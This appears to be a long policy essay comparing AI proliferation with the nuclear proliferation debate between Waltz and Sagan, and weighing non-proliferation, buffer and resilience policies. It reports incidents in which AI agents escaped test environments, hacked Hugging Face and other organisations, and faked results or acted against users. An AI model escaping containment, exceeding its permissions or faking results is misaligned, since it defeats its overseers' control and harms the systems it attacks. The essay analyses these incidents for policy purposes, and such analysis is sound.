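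Afterwards OpenAI locked away the main model's weights, isolated its tests more tightly, expanded automatic monitoring of the models' written reasoning, and reorganised its incident response. It concluded that safeguards must "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". Perrow's theory predicts trouble where events follow too quickly for people to step in, so safeguards that fast would at least address the right problem, though it is unknown whether OpenAI's measures work.

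The outside check on OpenAI's account was limited. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Three investigators spent a total of six days at the company, according to METR's summary in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The evidence of missed warnings in May and June, which supports Sagan most, therefore comes mainly from OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI has little reason to invent mistakes, but it may have left some out.

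Anthropic, Google and Meta have reported similar accidents, in which models got out of test environments and onto the internet without permission. Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers broke out of tests, faked results or acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. There are probably more, since METR can count only the incidents it learns about.

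### Do more owners mean more accidents?

If each of *n* owners has the same chance *p* of a serious accident in a year, and accidents are independent, the chance that at least one owner has an accident that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 per cent, that chance is about 9 per cent with nine owners, 17 per cent with eighteen (the highest number of nuclear states that Waltz mentioned) and 63 per cent with a hundred.

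AI has far more than a hundred owners if anyone running an open model counts, but they don't all have the same chance of an accident. The July attack happened at OpenAI, one of the leading companies, because its model was good enough to find new flaws in well-maintained software. An older model in a small firm couldn't have done it. The danger from additional owners grows as cheaper models gain that ability, and many of those owners will have no security team watching for alerts at night.

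So far, AI accidents have also been much smaller than the ones Sagan feared. A nuclear accident could destroy a city, whereas Hugging Face lost some data and had to secure its systems.

### Does a theory about armies apply to companies?

Sagan wrote about military officers, while companies build most frontier models. His theory of accidents still applies, because he took it from Perrow's work on civilian industry and extended it to armies. Sagan quotes Perrow saying that sales and production departments are in conflict "in all firms".

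Other parts of Sagan's case do depend on soldiers. In *More Will Be Worse* he argues that officers tend to favour preventive war because of who chooses a military career, how they train, and their preference for attacking first and winning decisively. Software engineers don't have that training, but they face a different pressure from competitors, who may release a better product first. OpenAI restarted its tests two days after discovering a serious break-in, but it doesn't give competition as the reason in its account.

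Companies may also be more open than armies. In 1962 someone altered the evidence of the Montana officers' safety violation, whereas OpenAI published a 37-page report roughly six weeks after the attack. But Hugging Face had already made the break-in public by the time OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own agents, which would have made it riskier for OpenAI to stay silent. An accident that stayed inside one company might get much less publicity.

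Sagan's main remedy for military mistakes was civilian control, and AI companies have no exact equivalent. In War on the Rocks, Rebecca Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies with the American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone. Congress can impeach a president, the cabinet can begin to remove one under the 25th Amendment, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, while the head of an AI company answers to investors.

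Government control wouldn't necessarily mean more caution. In Sagan's history, civilians restrained the officers, but in the Pentagon's supply-chain dispute with Anthropic, the company wanted the restrictions and the government didn't. Gibbons notes that courts found the Pentagon's action unlawful.

### Surety

The American military uses the word *surety* for keeping nuclear weapons "safe, secure, and under positive control". Gibbons contrasts this custody with the wide distribution that AI companies depend on, and cites the Hugging Face attack to argue that surety looks much harder to achieve for advanced AI than for warheads.

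She's probably right, but the July attack is an odd example of the dangers of wide release, because commercial distribution didn't cause it. The model that did most of the damage was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI claims that the safeguards on its public products, which it had deliberately turned off for the test, would have caught the behaviour.

Surety has to cover two problems with AI. The first is keeping people away from the weights, as an army keeps people away from a warhead. The July attack provides little evidence about this problem, because no one is known to have stolen weights in it. The second is keeping the model contained, which has no close nuclear equivalent because a warhead doesn't try to escape.

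Sagan's fear that states will attack a rival's programme before it succeeds is harder to apply to AI, because AI development has no obvious last moment when an attack would still work.

### Terrorists and criminals

Sagan thought that more nuclear states would give terrorists more chances to steal or buy a bomb. This worry is stronger for AI, since terrorists may not have to steal a model when they can download an open one, or pay for a closed one and try to get around its safeguards.

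Retaliation is also harder. Waltz counted on attackers' fear of discovery, but the July attack shows that this is a weak reassurance against cyberattacks. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't know that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, when it told the company. An attacker trying to hide might stay hidden much longer.

A terrorist with a model doesn't have a weapon yet. The danger depends on how much more harm someone can do with the model than without it, which researchers call *uplift*. There is good evidence that recent models can do difficult hacking on their own, but the evidence that they help beginners make biological weapons is thin.

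The best test so far is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial published in February 2026. It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience tasks resembling parts of the work of making a virus. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with nearly 7 per cent of the internet-only group, so the models gave no measurable advantage on the main result.

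The AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers combined the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Few people in either group finished the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect.

The trial is good evidence that in mid-2025 a chatbot couldn't turn most beginners into virologists in a few weeks. Much laboratory skill is manual and learned by practice. The trial is weaker evidence about trained biologists, who already have that skill and might benefit more from advice. It also didn't test the stronger models of 2026, and no similar trial of them seems to have been published. Amodei's fear of "a genius in everyone's pocket" is therefore neither confirmed nor refuted. A government may still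 want to act on this unproven risk, because one success could kill a great many people.

### What both men leave out

Waltz and Sagan both asked whether the spread of nuclear weapons makes countries safer. They could mostly leave out the economy because governments had already dealt with the peaceful benefits of nuclear technology separately. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace", under which countries could get nuclear technology if they agreed not to use it for weapons.

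Frontier AI's useful and dangerous abilities come in the same model, so its spread brings faster office work and better medical research as well as more people who could misuse it. Neither Waltz nor Sagan offers a way to weigh those benefits, because they were debating nuclear weapons and didn't need one.

Wider access also brings security benefits that Waltz and Sagan had no reason to consider. OpenAI's agents found flaws in the internal service, and OpenAI reported them to the service's maker, which could then fix them for other customers. Anthropic shared Mythos with selected organisations before a wider release so that they could repair their systems.

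However, wider access could help most people and still make the worst outcome more likely. If a thousand hospitals use a model to improve their security, each one gains something, but a single criminal group that uses the same model well may be able to shut down every hospital that was slow to install the fixes. Whether the benefit outweighs the risk depends on the ability in question and how quickly defenders act. For hacking, wide access among defenders may well be worth the risk. The case is much weaker for designing viruses, because the defences take far longer to arrive.

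| Argument | Does it hold for AI? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Waltz: a small force is enough, so followers needn't race | Mostly no | Older hacking models lose value as defenders repair software, and some leaders believe a lead could keep growing |
| Waltz: slow spread gives owners time to learn | No for open models, partly for training frontier models | Open models follow within months, and anyone can download them |
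| Waltz: visible horror makes leaders careful | Not so far | The accidents have been small and remote from public life |
| Waltz: secure retaliation keeps the peace | Not shown | AI has no agreed counterpart |
| Sagan: organisations have accidents even when they want safety | Yes, and it fits companies well | OpenAI missed repeated warnings before the July attack, and other developers have had similar accidents |
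| Sagan: owners may lose control of the weapon | Yes, in a new form | Models have got out of their test environments, which warheads can't do |
| Sagan: terrorists will find it easier to get the weapon | Yes for access, uncertain for harm | Anyone can download an open model, but the one randomised biology trial found no clear benefit for beginners |
| Both: the effect on security settles whether spread is good | No | Wide use also brings economic growth and better defences |

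## What policies follow from the proliferation frame, and what policies from its rivals?

Sagan's point that spread makes a dangerous technology easier for terrorists to get is the part of his argument that carries over best to AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the most detailed non-proliferation plan for AI, starts from the same worry and calls on governments to keep terrorists away from dangerous AI much as they have kept them away from plutonium. Most critics of the plan accept the danger but disagree about how long anyone can keep an AI capability rare, and about what to do in the meantime.

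### Keeping dangerous AI from rogue actors

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang aim their non-proliferation measures at "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. They don't include China, because they expect the great powers to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. They consider terrorists too unpredictable to deter this way, so they think governments have to limit what terrorists are able to do.

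*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that governments treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Anyone selling them would apply for a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Buyers with a good record could skip the licence if they reported every resale. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the declared chips were there, and tamper-evident cameras would monitor the racks between visits. Owners who declared a chip obsolete would have to let someone verify that it was out of use.

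Some of the checking could be automatic. A chip's firmware, the software closest to the hardware, could time signals from several landmarks to locate the chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, enough to tell what country it is in. A chip in the wrong country would shut down. Chips could also stop working unless the supplier regularly renewed a cryptographic permission, much as Apple can disable a stolen iPhone. Or they could connect only to chips on an approved list, so that nobody could secretly assemble a large cluster. Hendrycks and colleagues claim only that these features would reduce smuggling, but that would still help in suspected cases like Megaspeed's.

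It is less clear that tracking chips would stop terrorists. The paper's example of enforcement is a facility in Singapore that passes chips on to China, which isn't a rogue actor by the paper's definition. To justify the focus on chips, the paper cites a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing used to train a model and the model's performance on standard tests. That is good evidence that more computing makes a better model, but it doesn't show that a given ability will always need the same amount of computing. Most estimates have that amount falling severalfold each year. A terrorist could also download a finished model and not train anything. Tracking chips might do more against a state such as North Korea, which would need large clusters to train its own models or to run thousands of copies at once.

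Under the plan, companies would also limit which employees can reach the model weights and watch for insiders who might leak them. Governments would share intelligence about hackers and let companies vet job applicants more thoroughly. But Hendrycks and colleagues don't try to keep the weights from the best foreign spies. They write that more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and that forcing them out would send their talent abroad. They worry more about a developer publishing the weights of a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction, because nobody can undo a release, and terrorists are more likely than a rival superpower to use a biological weapon. They propose an international ban on releasing the weights of any model as good as an expert virologist.

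For models that stay on a company's servers, the plan relies on layers of safeguards. Developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests and would filter inputs and outputs. They would also check who their customers are, so that a virologist with a good reason could get help that an anonymous account could not. Governments would have to test the safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues do not propose the kind of licensing that nuclear reactors need, because good practice in AI changes every year and few agencies could keep up. They would rather presume developers partly liable when someone uses their model to cause a disaster.

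None of these safeguards protects a model whose weights are public, so preventing proliferation depends mostly on the ban on releases. That ban needs China's cooperation, because Chinese developers publish many of the best open models. Hendrycks and colleagues think China would have its own reasons to agree. The United States paid to secure Russia's loose uranium and chemical weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed, because neither government wanted terrorists to have them. This is a fair precedent, but American chip controls make it harder to follow because they are mostly aimed at China.

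### Borrowing the nuclear bargain

Some writers want states to make a deal on AI that resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under that treaty, members other than the five recognised nuclear powers agree not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

Nicholas Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and Robert Trager call their proposal "NPT+". It combines non-proliferation with norms of use: few states would hold the most dangerous AI, and those states would accept limits on its use. They argue that this is the only multilateral arrangement with a strong historical precedent for powerful military technologies. They think national standards could work for many uses of AI, but that countries racing each other will be tempted to relax them.

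The norm against using nuclear weapons is simple, since everyone can tell whether a government has used one. Governments would find it much harder to agree on norms for AI, which their own armies and spies use every day, and to notice when someone broke them.

Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", named after Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace", puts more weight on sharing. Member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and use controls on chips and cloud computing to stop outsiders from undercutting the rules. Without such controls, a company that disliked the rules could move to a country that had none. The plan has leverage because the United States and a few allies control most of the chip supply chain. According to Minval, Haydn Belfield of Google DeepMind has a similar idea, in which only states with adequate AI regulation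 could have powerful chips.

Sharing AI is easier than sharing nuclear technology in one respect, because a country can benefit from a frontier model over the internet without ever holding the weights. A country that receives a reactor also gains engineers and spent fuel, both of which would help it build a bomb. Using a model over the internet is a little like buying reactor fuel from abroad and sending the spent fuel back.

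But a supplier country can also cut off its customers, as the United States did in June 2026 with its export control on Anthropic's models. Any government considering giving up its own AI programme for access to another country's will remember that. O'Keefe's bargain would need a guarantee of access that American officials couldn't revoke overnight, and it's hard to see how an American president could give one.

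### How well the nuclear bargain has worked

How much a non-proliferation regime for AI could achieve depends partly on how much the nuclear one did. Allison and Herzog credit a robust regime with holding the number of nuclear states to nine. Asterisk's *the puzzle of non proliferation* gives more credit to the governments that stayed out, most of which weighed the pros and cons and decided against a bomb. International rules and pressure could create obstacles, but a country willing to "eat grass or leaves", as Pakistan's leader Zulfikar Ali Bhutto put it, could overcome them with time and luck.

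The *Foreign Affairs* essay that Minval republished goes further, arguing that the nuclear analogy gives the nuclear regime too much credit. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early weapons programmes under heavy pressure from Washington, which offered them protection and market access and threatened to withdraw military support if they refused. Sweden and Switzerland stopped because of the cost. Argentina and Brazil stopped after becoming democracies and turning towards cooperation with their neighbours. South Africa dismantled its six warheads as apartheid was ending. Libya gave in to long American and British pressure. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, which were determined and could withstand the pressure, all got the bomb.

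The essay also credits Israeli air strikes with destroying the Iraqi and Syrian programmes. This overstates what the 1981 strike on Iraq achieved, since inspectors found an Iraqi bomb design there in the 1990s.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because inspections can make it safe for a country to forgo weapons it already preferred not to have. Argentina and Brazil could give up their programmes more easily because each could check on the other, and in 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect both countries' plants. The treaty probably wasn't why most governments abstained, but it let those that preferred to abstain see that their neighbours were abstaining too.

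This is discouraging for AI, because countries lack the motive to abstain. Sweden lost very little by going without a bomb, but a country that goes without frontier models loses growth, and its companies will object. An AI treaty would have to create a willingness to abstain that mostly existed before the nuclear treaty.

The nuclear regime has also required decades of diplomacy, continuing spending on inspections, and military confrontation, as the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The United States and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and began attacking the country again in February 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that governments had to build the nuclear regime only once. They expect new digital technologies to keep raising the question of whether to restrict them,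 so an AI regime might permanently expand what governments control.

Critics have long said that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty protects the countries that already had the bomb. India has never signed it, and in 1998 the Indian politician Jaswant Singh called it "nuclear apartheid". The five recognised powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament, yet all of them were strengthening their arsenals in 2025. The grievance would be stronger with AI, because a rule that only well-regulated states may own powerful chips would favour countries that are already rich and already have them, and would hold back other countries' economies as well as their armies.

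China and France joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992, so it operated for its first two decades without two of the five states it recognised as nuclear powers. An AI agreement couldn't work with similar gaps, because a company outside it can publish its model weights and supply every country at once, whereas a nuclear power outside the treaty could help one country at a time, by sending engineers and equipment.

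It is also not obvious that arms control prevented nuclear war. Sagan described several near misses, and the *Foreign Affairs* essay adds one from the Cuban missile crisis, when an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace and the fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear weapons. A government that copies nuclear arrangements because they have worked for 81 years may be giving them credit for luck. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian summary of the essay, has a headline warning that the luck may run out.

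### Using the delay

Toner starts from the same danger as Hendrycks and colleagues but expects controls to fail sooner. She would rather use the adaptation buffer, the time before a new ability spreads, to prepare for what attackers will soon be able to do. She criticises advocates of open-source AI who stop at showing that controls would be draconian and wouldn't work, because showing this does not remove the danger.

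To prepare for hacking, governments could teach the operators of power grids and water systems about the coming threats and help them rework their security. They could also make sure widely used defensive software has the abilities of the newest models before attackers do, and plan how to recover from large attacks. To prepare for engineered viruses, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, fund vaccines and drugs that work against many viruses, and stockpile protective equipment. Toner says she isn't an expert in either field and offers these ideas only as a sketch.

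Toner accepts some non-proliferation as a way to lengthen the buffer. She favours the current practice of keeping the newest models private while open equivalents arrive months or years later. She would also start the buffer sooner by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. OpenAI said in early 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner took this as the start of the buffer for that ability. The randomised trial published a year later found no clear benefit for beginners, so she may have dated the start too early. That mistake would do little harm, since the protective equipment would be useful in any pandemic.

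Toner thinks many people who call for non-proliferation want something close to her own view. When she presses them, they turn out to want a delay of a year or two, often because they fear AI systems will escape human control, a fear they find harder to admit in public than a fear of terrorists. She admits that her strategy could fail if the buffer is too short, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She doesn't offer it as an answer to AI that people can't control.

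Kapoor and Narayanan would spend more on *resilience*, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, and less on restricting models. They call non-proliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. If a new method made training much cheaper, that chokepoint would disappear, and a society that had relied on it would be unprepared.

Critics of the proliferation frame draw their main evidence from the history of computer security. The American government tried to restrict encryption software in the 1990s and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later gave up, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Worms that spread through the early internet did billions of dollars of damage, yet governments didn't restrict access to computers. Software companies learned to build better browsers, pay people who reported flaws and issue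 fixes faster. For years, automatic tools have been better than people at finding flaws, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because they had better access to their own systems.

The comparison with older tools is only partly right, because those tools find places where a program breaks, but a skilled person still has to turn the flaw into an attack and carry it out. Mythos Preview completed AISI's whole simulated network attack on its own. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the transition will be rough for hospitals, schools and small government agencies, and that limiting access to the most advanced models might help in the short run.

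Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience requires more from governments than non-proliferation does. Hundreds of agencies, companies and local authorities would have to act, with money from Congress, while a president can quickly restrict a company alone. They think this explains why officials are drawn to restrictions, and they see it as a reason to improve ordinary government. A reader who doubts that the American government will improve in the next two years could see the same facts as a reason to prefer restrictions.

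Horowitz and Kahn, who reject the nuclear frame in AI Frontiers, favor sector-specific rules and international standards bodies. In aviation, for example, the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets technical standards, and national regulators apply them to their own airlines. If a country's regulator falls short, other countries may bar its airlines from their airports, so most countries try to comply. The system doesn't try to keep aircraft from any country. This approach suits most uses of AI, such as lending decisions or medical diagnosis, where companies will follow rules to stay in business. It does little to stop someone who wants to break into a hospital's network, because attackers won't seek certification.

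### One hacking ability over two years

The differences between these policies are clearest when they are applied to the same problem. Suppose an American company spends $100 million training a closed model that can find unknown flaws in well-protected software and build working attacks on them. Four months later, at the short end of the delay AISI has measured, an open-weight model can do the same. After two years, training such a model costs between $1 million and $11 million, and a copy may run on a good gaming computer.

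The measures proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues are most useful on the first day, when only one company has the ability. A criminal would have to steal the weights or use prompts to get past the model's safeguards, and these measures can make both difficult. Tracking chips adds nothing, because the company bought its chips legally. Toner's buffer also starts that day, but only if someone outside the company knows about the ability. If the company says nothing, the months pass without repairs. Chips for Peace would help if "sharing the benefits" included giving foreign banks and hospitals early use of the model for defence. A standards body would not help yet, because it would need years to agree on a new rule.

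By the fourth month, criminals can download an open model as good as the American company's, so the company's security no longer matters much to them. Its customer checks and filters stop only those who don't know about the open model. To prevent this, governments would have had to stop the other developer from training or publishing its model. Chip controls could do that to a developer in a country with few chips. They probably couldn't stop a Chinese developer, and only an agreement signed in advance would have prevented the model's release.

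How defenders used the four months now matters a great deal. Makers of major software can fix many flaws in that time, but their customers also have to install the fixes. Publishing a fix can even help attackers by revealing where the flaw was, as Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox showed. If defenders spent the four months finding flaws but did little to get the fixes installed, the users slowest to update could be worse off than before.

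After two years, a government that still wanted to keep the ability rare would have to monitor a very large number of people. Kapoor and Narayanan expect it to end up licensing models, restricting open weights and perhaps controlling what researchers may publish. By then the ability is also less dangerous, because companies have used newer models to fix the flaws it can find in well-maintained software. The systems still at risk are those nobody updates, such as a hospital scanner whose maker stopped supporting its software years ago. Resilience policies can pay to replace the scanner, and standards can require manufacturers to keep issuing security fixes. A non-proliferation policy does not help the hospital, though it can still slow the spread of newer models.

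The same timetable looks much worse for a model that can help someone design a dangerous virus. Four months is far too short to develop and distribute a vaccine, and two years may not be enough. Hendrycks and colleagues' case is strongest here, because each month of delay is worth more. But the open model arrives just as fast, and training costs fall at a similar rate.

Governments can act instead on the other things an attacker needs. A company that makes DNA to order can check who the customer is and whether the sequence belongs to a dangerous virus. Toner recommends this screening, as do Kapoor and Narayanan, and Hendrycks and colleagues use it as a model for their AI safeguards. Of the policies in this debate, it is the closest to controlling uranium, because it denies an attacker a physical input that somebody has to make and ship. An attacker might evade screening, since laboratories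 can buy machines that make short pieces of DNA. But it works whether or not the attacker had help from AI, and it doesn't weaken each time someone releases a better model.

### Limited releases in 2026

Companies and the American government have already tried versions of these policies. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos. Leicht and Phillips-Robins report in *The Next Mythos Moments* (2026) that defenders of important software, such as Mozilla and the security company Palo Alto Networks, used this access to find and repair flaws before attackers could use them. They suggest that a few weeks' head start might have been all these defenders needed.

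Several companies with early access also warned that Mythos could undermine the security of critical American infrastructure, and the government began looking for a response. In early June the White House set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. Less than two weeks later it banned access to Mythos worldwide and barred the public release of OpenAI's latest model. It banned Mythos because of a vulnerability that Anthropic claimed was common in openly available models. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, wanted developers to prove that a model was safe before release, as drug companies must. At the end of June officials lifted the restrictions on both companies.

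The April release and the June ban both limited who could use Mythos, and either could count as non-proliferation. The April release gave the model to defenders who could fix things and kept it from others for a while, which is what Toner means by using a buffer. She wrote in 2025 that if this kind of friction counts as non-proliferation, she is in favour of it. Hendrycks and colleagues could also cite the release as an example of customer checks. The June ban took the model away from defenders as well, without a stated plan for what anyone should do in the meantime. If Anthropic was right about the vulnerability, attackers could find the same weakness using models that the ban didn't cover.

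Kapoor and Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, list three features that make a government's response to technology "extraordinary": it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies that aren't themselves the attackers, and bypasses the normal rulemaking process. The June ban had all three, while the voluntary process of two weeks earlier had hardly any. Kapoor and Narayanan think that kind of testing could give defenders more time.

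OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6 Astra is harder to classify. In September the company sold the model widely but put extra restrictions on its most advanced hacking abilities. If OpenAI loosens the restrictions as software makers repair the flaws that Astra finds, it will have created a buffer. If it keeps them indefinitely, it will be trying to keep a fixed ability rare, and an open model will probably make that ability common anyway. If open models keep trailing by the delay AISI has measured, one would match Astra's hacking between January and April 2027. Until then, defenders without special access would be worse equipped than they needed to be.

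Limited releases also divide companies and hospitals into haves and have-nots, as the nuclear treaty divides countries. The developer decides who counts as a defender. Mozilla is an obvious choice because hundreds of millions of people use its browser. A regional water company in Portugal is less likely to be chosen, although it may be easier to attack. In late June, access also depended on nationality, because only American partners could use Mythos.

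Rebecca Gibbons, in War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, wants to create "space and time" for the American government to deal with the threats from advanced AI. Leicht and Phillips-Robins would have the government use that time to hire more people at CAISI, its AI testing centre, and develop tests for open models that assume attackers will remove the safeguards. Without such tests, they expect officials alarmed by an open model to hand the matter to intelligence agencies or the military, which favour secrecy and would probably impose restrictions. For biological threats, they want DNA screening, disease monitoring and stockpiles in place before a dangerous model exists, because these take too long to set up afterwards.

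They also point out that crackdowns can shorten the next buffer. Nothing compels a company to tell the government if it discovers a dangerous biological ability in its next model. Executives who watched what happened to Anthropic in June might hesitate to volunteer the information, and officials would lose the time they needed to prepare.
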